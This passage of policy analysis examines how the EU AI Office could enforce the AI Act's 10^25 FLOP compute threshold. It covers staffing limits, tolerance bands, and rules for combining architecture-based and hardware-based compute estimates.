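The size of the EU AI Office's enforcement team limits how many declarations it can audit. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) puts the team at 38 people, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts it at 36. If the projected 165 models exceed the threshold by the end of 2028 and the team does not grow, each member will have more than four models to supervise, plus any just below the threshold. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power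 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain considers the planned staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people by 2030.

The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The Office would then have fewer declarations to check, but developers would no longer automatically notify it of models between the current threshold and the new one.

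### Rules for borderline cases

The simplest remedy is a tolerance band, but its effect depends on how the regulator treats figures inside it. If the Commission agreed not to pursue providers less than 30 per cent above the threshold, it would in practice raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers could plan for the higher figure, and the same disputes about errors would arise there.

With a band below the threshold, the Commission could instead require any provider with an estimate of at least 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP to submit its calculation, without extending the systemic-risk duties to models in the band. It would then receive the calculation for every model whose actual compute was above 10^25 FLOP, as long as the provider's estimate was within the permitted margin. If there were 20 models per factor of ten in compute, the Commission would receive about two extra calculations, and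 if there were 84, about ten. Some models would also fall close to the new line, but a mistake there would mean some paperwork for the provider rather than a full set of safety duties.

The Commission could also make both estimation methods compulsory, as Erben and colleagues recommend. Providers could then no longer choose the method that gave the lower result. However, they would have to disclose the number of parameters and tokens, which many regard as trade secrets, and the Commission would have to protect that information.

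A rule that uses two estimates must also specify how to combine them, because the choice of average can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. The model guidance in Erben and colleagues' annex uses the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower figure. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25 and the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, both just above it.

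The hardware method would be more consistent if the guidelines defined utilisation as model FLOP utilisation, averaged over the whole run. But that figure is calculated from the architecture-based count, so neither method would be an independent check on the other. The Commission could instead divide the architecture-based total by the most the chips could have computed in the hours shown on a cloud bill, and question any provider whose implied utilisation was outside the normal range.

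Assuming the same utilisation for everyone, such as 40 per cent, would be easier to administer and would keep the methods separate, but the result would then depend on the efficiency of the software. A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation would count as 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold, while a larger run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 50 per cent would count as 9.6 × 10^24, below it.

A stricter rule would use the higher of the two estimates unless the provider could explain the difference. A developer would gain nothing by submitting a low figure beside an accurate one, but developers with uncertain data would face a lower effective threshold. If the true total were midway between the estimates on a logarithmic scale, a typical 1.4-fold gap would lower the threshold to about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a twofold gap to 7.1 × 10^24. With 20 models per factor of ten in compute, the rule would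 cover one to three extra models.

Those providers would need a way to correct the count. The existing procedure for contesting a classification would not help them much, because it deals with capability. A short review of the calculation alone, with a deadline for the Commission to answer, would make the stricter rule fairer, but the same small team would have to do it.
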